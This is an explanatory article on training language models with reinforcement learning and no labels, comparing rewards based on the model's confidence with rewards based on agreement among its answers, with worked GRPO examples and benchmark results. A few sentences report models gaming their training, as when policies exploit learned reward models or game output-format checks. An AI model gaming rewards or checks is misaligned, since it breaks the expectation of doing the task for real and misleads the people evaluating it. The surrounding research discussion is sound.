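# Reinforcement learning without labels for language models: rewarding confidence versus rewarding agreement

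## What is reinforcement learning without labels, and why train a language model this way?

Reinforcement learning without labels trains a language model on problems that have definite right answers, without giving the training program those answers. The model attempts each problem, usually several times, and a formula turns some property of the attempts into a score. Most of the research uses either confidence, which is how strongly the model's probabilities favour the words it wrote, or agreement, which is how many of its attempts end in the same answer. Training on either can raise accuracy in mathematics, but it can also entrench errors, because a model can be confident and consistent about a wrong answer.

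### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model responds to a text, called the prompt, by writing one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one of them. The response is all the text produced this way, including both the reasoning and the final answer. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. A rollout is a complete response drawn from the policy during training, and its reward is a number that scores it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with high rewards more probable.

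In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the rewards. Mathematics and code allow a simpler method, in which a program compares the final answer with a stored solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, lists three advantages of the check: it needs almost no resources to run, it returns the same score every time, and it is hard to game as long as passing it means doing the task.

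The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for a required layout, and with no human-written reasoning to imitate. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this training because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in large runs. The method still needed a stored answer or a set of test cases for every problem.

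### One training step, with numbers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in most work on label-free training. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network by sampling a group of rollouts for the same prompt and comparing each rollout's reward with the group's average.

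Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and eight rollouts end as follows.

| Final answer | Number of rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 15 | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 for each correct rollout and (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77 for each of the others. GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct responses and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other five, with a push proportional to the advantage. A clipping rule stops the push on a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion since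 sampling. The probabilities of unsampled responses also change, because all responses depend on the same parameters.

The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that with 0-or-1 rewards, if a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With one success in eight rollouts, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

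Mroueh also proved that, under mild assumptions, repeated steps of this kind converge to a success rate above the starting model's, where success means a reward of 1. This guarantees a higher rate of correct answers if the reward comes from an answer key, but with any other fixed 0-or-1 rule it guarantees only more of the outputs that rule rewards. GRPO uses only the reward values, not their source, so label-free training can adopt it unchanged.

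Many versions of the objective include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a constant the researchers choose. For a fixed reward, the best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model answers 12 on 37.5% of its attempts, and 12 earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. The best policy then answers 12 on about 62% of attempts when β is 1, on 82% when β is 0.5, and on more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

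The penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a flawed reward. Even program-checked rewards can need that limit. Mroueh cites a 2024 experiment by Lambert and colleagues in which a model under a weak penalty gamed checks on the form of its output. But the penalty holds back good departures as well as bad ones, and some developers have dropped it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, since updated) describes training recipes without it for the models OLMo 3 and Magistral.

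### Ways of counting right answers

Because a model's responses are sampled at random, accuracy can be measured in several ways, and these measures can move in different directions during training. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct. Researchers estimate it by averaging over many responses per problem, and some call the estimate avg@k, where k is the number of responses. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among k responses.

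The eight rollouts in the table show how much these measures can differ. Their avg@8 is 37.5%. They count as a success for pass@8 because the correct answer, 12, appears among them, but as a failure for maj@8 because 15 wins the vote. If each attempt is independently right with probability 0.375, pass@8 is 1 − 0.625⁸, or nearly 98%, so a model can reach an answer that it seldom gives.

Pass@k and maj@k help to distinguish gains in a model's underlying ability from more reliable use of the ability it already has. *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO and found that maj@k had risen but pass@k had not. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had promoted correct answers already within the model's range and had not added fundamental ability. The result comes from one model in early 2024, trained with a learned reward model, so it is limited evidence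 about reinforcement learning in general. Whether training adds ability is a pressing question for label-free methods, because no outside information enters their reward.

### Why labels run short

A checking program makes scoring easy, but somebody still has to supply the answer that it checks against. In their survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write that every new task needs a new answer or test, and that these are expensive to produce in expert domains. They give no cost figures, so it is unclear how much money label-free training would save. Paid labels also contain errors. According to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of the marks are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked the steps of mathematical solutions.

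The more ambitious argument for training without labels is that as models reach or pass specialists in some field, reliable answers become hard to get at any price. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give this reason alongside the cost of labelling in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. Yang and colleagues add that near the limit of expert ability, human evaluators may need a model's help to find mistakes.

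The experiments test one of these two arguments more directly than the other. Researchers typically take mathematics problems with known answers, withhold the answers from the reward, and then use them to measure the result. This tests whether a model can learn without using labels that exist. The results are weaker evidence about problems that no person can solve, where a model's confidence may relate differently to correctness.

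### Rewards from inside the model

He and colleagues define unsupervised RLVR as reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks whose true answers are difficult to obtain, using substitute rewards that require no human effort. "Verifiable" means that each task has an answer that could in principle be checked, although nobody checks it during training. This excludes the broader "self-rewarding" methods in which a model grades its own essays or advice. "Unsupervised" describes only the reward, since people usually still write the problems and decide how to extract a final answer from a response.

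He and colleagues then divide the rewards by source. Intrinsic rewards come only from the probabilities or sampled answers of the model being trained. External rewards come from another source, such as a large body of unlabelled text or a program that can test a solution without being given the correct one.

Intrinsic rewards fall into two families:

- Certainty-based rewards score a response by the model's own token probabilities, on the assumption that higher confidence goes with correctness.
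- Ensemble-based rewards score a response by its agreement with other responses to the same prompt, on the assumption that consistency across samples goes with correctness.

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two families as He and colleagues, in nearly the same words, but calls them "determinism-based" and "aggregation-based" rather than certainty-based and ensemble-based. Its example of a determinism-based method is RENT, which rewards low entropy (entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread, so a confident model has low entropy). He and colleagues list RENT as certainty-based. TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, rewards the majority answer. Du and colleagues classify it as aggregation-based, and He and colleagues classify it as ensemble-based.

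Both assumptions are statistical, and either can fail on a given problem. Without the answer key, a majority vote over the same eight rollouts treats 15 as correct, so four rollouts earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The update now raises the probability of the four responses that end in 15 and lowers that of the three that end in 12, the reverse of what the true answer would have done. A certainty-based reward would score each response separately, and the outcome would depend on whether the model wrote its 12s or its 15s with more concentrated probabilities. Yang and colleagues caution that neither low entropy nor a high response probability can be read as the probability of being correct unless someone has calibrated it against outside evidence.

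The assumptions hold often enough across many problems to be useful. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 14,000 mathematics problems and measured its average pass@1 on eight benchmarks, six of them mathematical. The model scored 44.9% before this training, 53.5% after GRPO with true answers, 50.2% after TTRL and 47.1% after RENT. On this one model, rewarding agreement produced about three fifths of the gain from using labels, and rewarding confidence produced about a quarter.

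### Older relatives

The idea of learning from a model's own confident predictions predates large language models, and He and colleagues trace it to semi-supervised classification, where only a few examples have labels. In 2004 Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimization, which trains a classifier to be accurate on the labelled examples and to make low-entropy predictions on the rest. If examples of the same class lie in clusters, the boundary between classes should run through the sparse regions between them. Predictions near the boundary are uncertain, so penalizing uncertainty moves the boundary away from the clusters. Dong-Hyun Lee's 2013 pseudo-label method has a similar effect but is cruder. It trains the model on the class the model rates most probable, as though that were the true label.

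In 2020, Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced Tent, which applied entropy minimization to test-time adaptation. Tent adjusts a small part of a trained image classifier's parameters to make its predictions less uncertain on unlabeled images unlike those it was trained on.

A more recent precursor of rewards for agreement is self-consistency decoding, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. The model reasons through a problem several times and returns the most common final answer. This vote selects among the model's outputs without changing the model. The benefit can be large even for a strong model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. If the majority answer is right more often than a single response is, it can serve as a training signal for single responses. *CPMobius* (2026) describes the resulting reward as treating the majority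 answer as correct and checking each response against it.

A language model in reinforcement learning writes both the text on which its confidence is measured and the answers that make up the vote, whereas an image classifier trained with the older methods cannot change the image it is given. Training can therefore raise the language model's reward by changing what it writes, whether or not more of its answers are right.

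## How does a model learn from its own confidence?

A certainty-based reward combines the model's token probabilities into one score per response. Researchers have computed this score in several ways, and two of them can rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders.

### Five measures of confidence

He et al. list five such rewards, shown in the table in one notation. A response has T tokens, pₜ(j) is the probability the model gave to token j at step t, and yₜ is the token it wrote at that step. V is the vocabulary size, and ln is the natural logarithm.

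| Reward | Method | Formula | Tokens scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ ln(V·pₜ(j)) | All |
| Negative token-level entropy | RENT, EM-RL-token | (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) ln pₜ(j) | All |
| Average log-probability | EM-RL-sequence | (1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ) | All |
| Response probability | RLSC | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | All |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | RLSF | (1/M) Σₜ (largest pₜ − second-largest pₜ) | The M tokens of the final answer |

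*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses the model's self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between the uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V, and the model's next-token distribution. A model with no preference among tokens scores zero. The divergence weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the score is high when the model gives most tokens a probability far below 1/V.

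Entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. RENT rewards low entropy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of a method called EM-RL. One also rewards low entropy, and the other, EM-RL-sequence, rewards the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. These rewards are closely related, because the average log-probability of a token drawn from a distribution is the negative of that distribution's entropy. They can still differ on a single rollout. If the model draws an unlikely token from a concentrated distribution, the entropy and the log-probability at that step are both low, so the entropy reward is high and the log-probability reward is low.

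Agarwal and colleagues sum these quantities over the response, while He and colleagues restate them as averages. With a sum, a longer response scores lower than a shorter one that has the same confidence per token.

Reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC) rewards each response y with p(y), the probability the model assigns to the whole response. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) arrived at this method in *Confidence Is All You Need* by asking what majority voting optimizes. The average reward over the model's responses is Σ p(y)², the chance that two independent responses are identical. This resembles a reward for agreement, except that the responses must match word for word, not only in their final answers.

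Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) scores only the final answer (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*). It takes the gap between the two highest probabilities at each answer token and averages the gaps. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. To find the answer, RLSF appends "So the answer is" to the response, lets the model restate its answer, and searches the original response for the matching text.

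### A four-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. In one context, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to one token and 0.033 to each of the others. In another, it assigns 0.49 to each of two tokens and 0.01 to each of the other two.

| Measure | Clear favourite | Near coin-flip | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.43 | 0.79 | Clear favourite |
| Log-probability of a likeliest token | −0.11 | −0.71 | Clear favourite |
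| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 0.87 | 0 | Clear favourite |
| Self-certainty | 1.19 | 1.27 | Near coin-flip |

Self-certainty gives the opposite ranking because it rewards giving tokens very low probability. The coin-flip distribution gives two tokens a probability of 0.01 each, and each contributes −ln(4 × 0.01), or 3.22, before the division by four. The three unlikely tokens in the other distribution contribute 2.01 each. The effect is stronger with a real vocabulary, such as the roughly 150,000 tokens used by Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. There, the two most likely tokens make up a tiny share of the average, so self-certainty mostly measures how little probability the model gives the rest.

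Neither entropy nor self-certainty always gives the better ranking. An entropy reward penalizes a model for being split almost evenly between "so" and "thus" in a proof, even though either word would do. Self-certainty can miss real doubt, such as a nearly even split between 12 and 15 as the final answer.

### From a score to an update

Intuitor changes only the reward in GRPO, replacing the correctness score with each rollout's self-certainty. It still standardizes rewards within the group and applies the advantage to the reasoning as well as the answer. An entropy or log-probability reward can replace the correctness score in the same way. Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current policy, so the measure changes as the model does, a design choice that Wang and colleagues single out.

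Confidence scores almost never tie, so even a group in which every rollout is right, or every rollout is wrong, produces an update. The standardization also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Three rollouts with self-certainties of 20.01, 20.00 and 19.99 receive advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as rollouts with scores of 30, 20 and 10.

EM-RL uses REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, instead of GRPO. It takes each rollout's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts for that prompt. REINFORCE with this leave-one-out baseline is usually called RLOO. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a simpler method, EM-FT, which samples a response and adjusts the parameters directly to lower the entropy at each of its tokens, much as ordinary fine-tuning lowers a loss.

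*Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that the token-level methods each follow only part of the entropy gradient. Changing the parameters affects both which texts the model writes and how uncertain it is at each step of a given text. EM-RL-token treats the entropy of a sampled text as a fixed reward, so it accounts only for the change in which texts appear. EM-FT holds the text fixed, so it accounts only for the change in uncertainty along it. EM-RL-sequence follows the full gradient, because the term it omits is the average of the gradient of ln p(y), which is zero since the probabilities of all responses always sum to one.

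RLSC samples 16 responses to a question and raises the log-probability of each one, without comparing them to each other. Each response is weighted by its probability plus a small constant, α. The constant may matter more than the model's confidence. If every token in a 300-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Li and colleagues recommend values of α such as 0.1, which would make the weights of all responses of that length practically equal.

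RLSF turns confidence into preferences between responses. For each prompt, the model generates ten responses, one from each of its ten most likely first tokens, and always chooses the most likely next token after that. RLSF ranks the responses by the gap score and forms pairs in which the more confident response counts as the better one. These pairs can train a reward model for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO, or train the policy without a reward model through direct preference optimization (DPO). Although the score depends only on the answer, the preference covers the whole response, so training also reinforces the reasoning that led to a confident answer.

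### Intuitor in mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They sampled seven rollouts per problem and compared Intuitor with two versions of GRPO, one that rewarded matching the true answer and one that rewarded matching the most common answer. They tested the models on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (500 held-out MATH problems), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and CRUXEval-O (predicting what a short program outputs). The 3-billion-parameter model had these accuracies, in percent.

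| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, true answers | GRPO, most common answer | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, Intuitor's gain was roughly three quarters of the gain from labels and slightly smaller than the gain from the vote. It did better than both on the two code benchmarks, although all three runs trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Intuitor's reward, which covers the whole response and not just its result. After training with Intuitor, the models often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code, even when the prompt asked for a different layout.

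The advantage in code did not hold at every size. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 2.6% to 20.0% after training with true answers and to 19.0% with Intuitor. The model started below the 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that it struggled more with the task's format than with programming. This problem was clearer in the smallest model, which produced repetitive nonsense under the chat-style prompt and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Intuitor raised that score to 71.1%. Most of the gain must come from learning to respond coherently, since a model could not learn school arithmetic from scratch in one pass over 7,500 unlabelled problems.

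Intuitor also raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark for models outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, went from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% when trained with true answers. OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose training data are public, went from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% when trained with true answers.

Zhao and colleagues also combined self-certainty rewards with rewards based on true answers on the 3-billion-parameter model. Averaging the advantages from the two gave 63.2% on MATH500, no better than true answers alone. One pass over the data with Intuitor followed by one with true answers gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with true answers. Rewarding confidence may therefore work better before labelled training than during it, though this was a single comparison on one small model.

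### Entropy as the reward

RENT's developers reported gains with Qwen and Mistral models of several sizes on mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Du and colleagues found only a small gain from RENT in the comparison described earlier.

Agarwal and colleagues obtained much larger gains by minimizing entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and a related coding model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, on 25,000 programming problems. The reinforcement learning methods used four rollouts per problem. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

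| Training | Labels | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Reward for agreement | No | 40.7 | – |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |

On these averages, EM-RL-token scored slightly higher than GRPO and slightly lower than RLOO, both trained with true answers. EM-FT sampled only one response per problem, so it used about a thirteenth of the computation of labelled GRPO. It came within two points of labelled GRPO in mathematics but barely helped with coding. The agreement reward has no coding score because it relies on counting matching answers, and two correct programs seldom match as text. Confidence rewards can be used for coding because they don't need matching answers.

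Agarwal and colleagues stopped every reinforcement learning run early based on a validation set, which presumably had answers, so their procedure probably used some labels. When to stop matters with this kind of reward, because *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) finds that lowering the entropy beyond a certain point can make reasoning worse. It also reports meaningful gains after as few as ten training steps, which are probably too few for the model to learn much new knowledge.

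The third method of Agarwal and colleagues, EM-INF, involves no training. Before the program draws each token, it adjusts the model's raw scores for the candidate tokens by 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent until their entropy falls to a set floor. The most likely token stays the same, so the method would have no effect if the program always chose that token. It helps by making the program draw unlikely tokens less often. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the mathematics average from 40.5% to 42.0%, but a simpler baseline that lowers the sampling temperature until the entropy is low enough reached 43.3%.

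Agarwal and colleagues give more prominence to a result on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 4.6% to 10.7% on the full problems, above the 9.2% of GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. But the scores are consistent with a test of about 65 problems, so the gap between 9.2% and 10.7% would be a single problem. On the subproblems, which are more numerous, GPT-4o still scored higher, 35.4% to 27.1%.

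### Whole-response probability and the answer gap

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLSC for only 10 or 20 steps on problems from the 2024 AIME. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 26.7% on the AIME itself, from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science problems. They did not compare RLSC with labelled training. They also acknowledge that the original model often "fails to function properly" under their direct evaluation, so some of the gain probably comes from fixing that failure. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved by 26.8 points on MATH500 but lost 3.4 points on GPQA.

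The gains from RLSF were smaller, and van Niekerk and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. After training with PPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved its accuracy on GSM8K from 53.7% to 58.6%. The original model can match that by generating ten responses per question and returning the most confident answer, but the trained model needs only one response. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.9 to 41.9 points. On a test of common-sense questions, the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 54.5% to 61.1%, and the gap shrank from 25.1 to 19.6 points. So training on confidence does not always make a model more overconfident, at least when the reward covers only the answer and training is short.

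### A reward from gradients

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) proposed a more recent method, VIGOR, in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*. It uses more than the output probabilities, measuring how strongly training on each response would change the model's parameters. VIGOR computes the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, takes the gradient of that average with respect to the parameters, and measures the gradient's length, or norm, without applying the gradient. The smaller the norm, the higher the reward.

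The four-token example shows why the gradient norm is related to confidence. The gradient for writing a likeliest token, taken with respect to the four tokens' raw scores, has a norm of 0.12 for the clear favourite and 0.71 for the near coin-flip, because a token that already has a high probability calls for little change. Unlike the other rewards, VIGOR uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, so the same token probabilities can produce different norms.

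VIGOR corrects the norm for response length before using it as a reward. The contributions of different tokens partly cancel in a long response, so the average norm fell from about 180 for responses of 250 tokens to about 90 for responses of 1,000. Multiplying by √T, where T is the number of tokens, removes this trend and gives roughly 2,850 in both cases. VIGOR then rewards each response only by the rank of its corrected norm. With eight rollouts, the rewards run in equal steps from −1 for the largest corrected norm to +1 for the smallest, and GRPO proceeds as usual.

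Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 42.6% to 69.8% with VIGOR, 66.5% with Intuitor and 67.1% with true answers. For the 3-billion-parameter model, VIGOR and true answers tied at about 59%, two points above Intuitor. But when they trained the smaller model on programming problems instead, Intuitor had a higher coding average than VIGOR, 25.4% to 23.6%.

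Wen and colleagues also measured how well Intuitor's training on mathematics transfers to code. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.8% after Intuitor, close to the figure from Zhao and colleagues, but only 7.4% after training with true answers, where Zhao and colleagues had 20.0%. Intuitor's result is therefore the more reproducible of the two, and its lead over labelled training depends on how well the labelled run goes. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 36.9% to 24.5% after Intuitor and to 32.7% after VIGOR, but rose to 38.2% with true answers. Zhao and colleagues had seen no such fall.

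### What has to be true within a group

Papers usually justify confidence rewards on the grounds that confident models tend to be correct. GRPO requires a narrower condition because it compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. Within that group, the more confident rollouts must be correct more often than the less confident ones.

A model's confidence could predict correctness well across problems without predicting it among attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model is highly confident in all its attempts at easy problems, which are mostly right, and hesitant in all its attempts at hard ones, which are mostly wrong. If confidence had no relation to correctness within each problem, GRPO would subtract out the useful differences between problems and train on noise.

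If p is the fraction of a group's rollouts that are correct, and ρ is the correlation between confidence and correctness within the group, the correct rollouts receive an average advantage of ρ√((1 − p)/p). When an answer key replaces confidence as the reward, ρ is 1, which gives Mroueh's formula for labelled rewards. In a group with three correct rollouts out of eight, the average is +1.29 with the key and +0.26 with confidence if ρ is 0.2. If ρ is −0.2, the average is −0.26, and training makes the correct responses less likely.

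Wen and colleagues measured this relationship for the gradient norm. They ranked the eight rollouts for each prompt by reward, early in the 3-billion-parameter model's training on MATH, and computed the accuracy at each rank.

| Rank by reward | Accuracy at step 10 (%) | Accuracy at step 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 67.9 | 69.8 |
| 4 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
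| 5 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| 6 | 60.7 | 66.0 |
| 7 | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| 8 (lowest) | 52.7 | 63.4 |

Accuracy falls with each lower rank, so the assumption held on average, but the relationship is weak. Even the lowest-ranked rollouts, which receive a reward of −1, were right more than half the time. Across all prompts, the figures give a correlation between reward and correctness of about 0.12 at step 10 and about 0.06 at step 20. The correlation would be somewhat higher among prompts with both right and wrong rollouts, the only ones where a ranking can help. Wen and colleagues attribute the weaker relationship at step 20 to the model approaching convergence, but about a third of its rollouts were still wrong.

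The evidence for self-certainty is less direct. Zhao and colleagues compared correct and incorrect responses on MATH500 after training and found significantly higher self-certainty among the correct ones. The separation was clearest in the model trained with Intuitor. Because the comparison pools different problems, it supports the claim that correct responses tend to have higher self-certainty overall, but it doesn't show whether this holds among responses to the same problem.

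Agarwal and colleagues found two cases in which entropy-based training barely improved accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLOO with labels raised MATH500 accuracy from 40.6% to 52.0%, while the three entropy-based methods reached between 41.0% and 42.2%. They suggest that the model lacked the reasoning habits that would make its confidence informative. The second case was a task in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to predict a person's attitude to a new situation from statements about that person's values. It scored 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% afterwards.

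## How does a model learn from agreement among its own answers?

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, the majority-vote method that later work on ensemble-based rewards usually uses as its baseline.

### One step of TTRL

For each problem, a training step runs as follows.

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response.
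3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.
4. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 responses.

Counting all 64 answers makes the vote more reliable, and updating on only half of the responses saves computation. TTRL takes a new vote each time a problem comes up, so the pseudo-label can change during training. In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues proposed a method that instead used a vote to select responses and then fine-tuned the model on them. TTRL can improve the model further than that method, because its final accuracy can exceed that of the starting model's vote.

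The majority reward also works with algorithms other than GRPO. On MATH500, Zuo and colleagues got similar learning curves with PPO and with PRIME, which also scores intermediate steps. Self-Rewarded Training, a method from the same period, uses the same reward.

### Results on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train each model separately on each benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The results therefore show how well a model can adapt to a known set of unanswered questions, which is easier than answering new ones. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after training. AMC is another set of American competition problems.

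| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
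| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Every model improved greatly in mathematics, but the gains on GPQA were small, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse there. GPQA questions have four options, so its starting score of 29.1% was barely better than guessing, and its votes probably carried little information. Other models have gained more on GPQA. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and raised its score from 36.4% to 48.5%.

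Outside the Qwen family, Zuo and colleagues found that Mistral-Nemo-Instruct improved from 15.4% to 24.8% on the AMC but fell from 0.8% to zero on the AIME. A Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on the AIME, so the method can also help models with extensive training in reasoning.

Some of the largest gains may come from the model learning to finish and format its responses rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH500 into five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. The original model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level, which would be odd if it usually finished and formatted its responses correctly. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest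 level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%, which the paper attributes to a lack of prior knowledge.

To see how much the lack of labels mattered, Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH500 questions with the true answers. The TTRL curve came close to the labelled one. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, so the model had not just memorized particular answers. Bai and colleagues still see a risk that a model trained on a small, fixed set will learn the wording of the questions. They had the model reword the questions and trained it on those versions too. Qwen3-4B then averaged about 62% over the same four benchmarks, compared with 54% for plain TTRL.

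### Giving each answer its share

Majority voting gives no reward to an answer that comes a close second. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this all-or-nothing reward with a graded one, in a method called entropy-minimized policy optimization (EMPO). EMPO clusters the G responses to a problem by meaning and gives each response a reward of |c|/G, where |c| is the number of responses in its cluster.

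The two rewards can be compared on the eight rollouts used earlier, where the correct answer is 12.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.375 | −0.26 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.500 | +0.77 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −2.32 |

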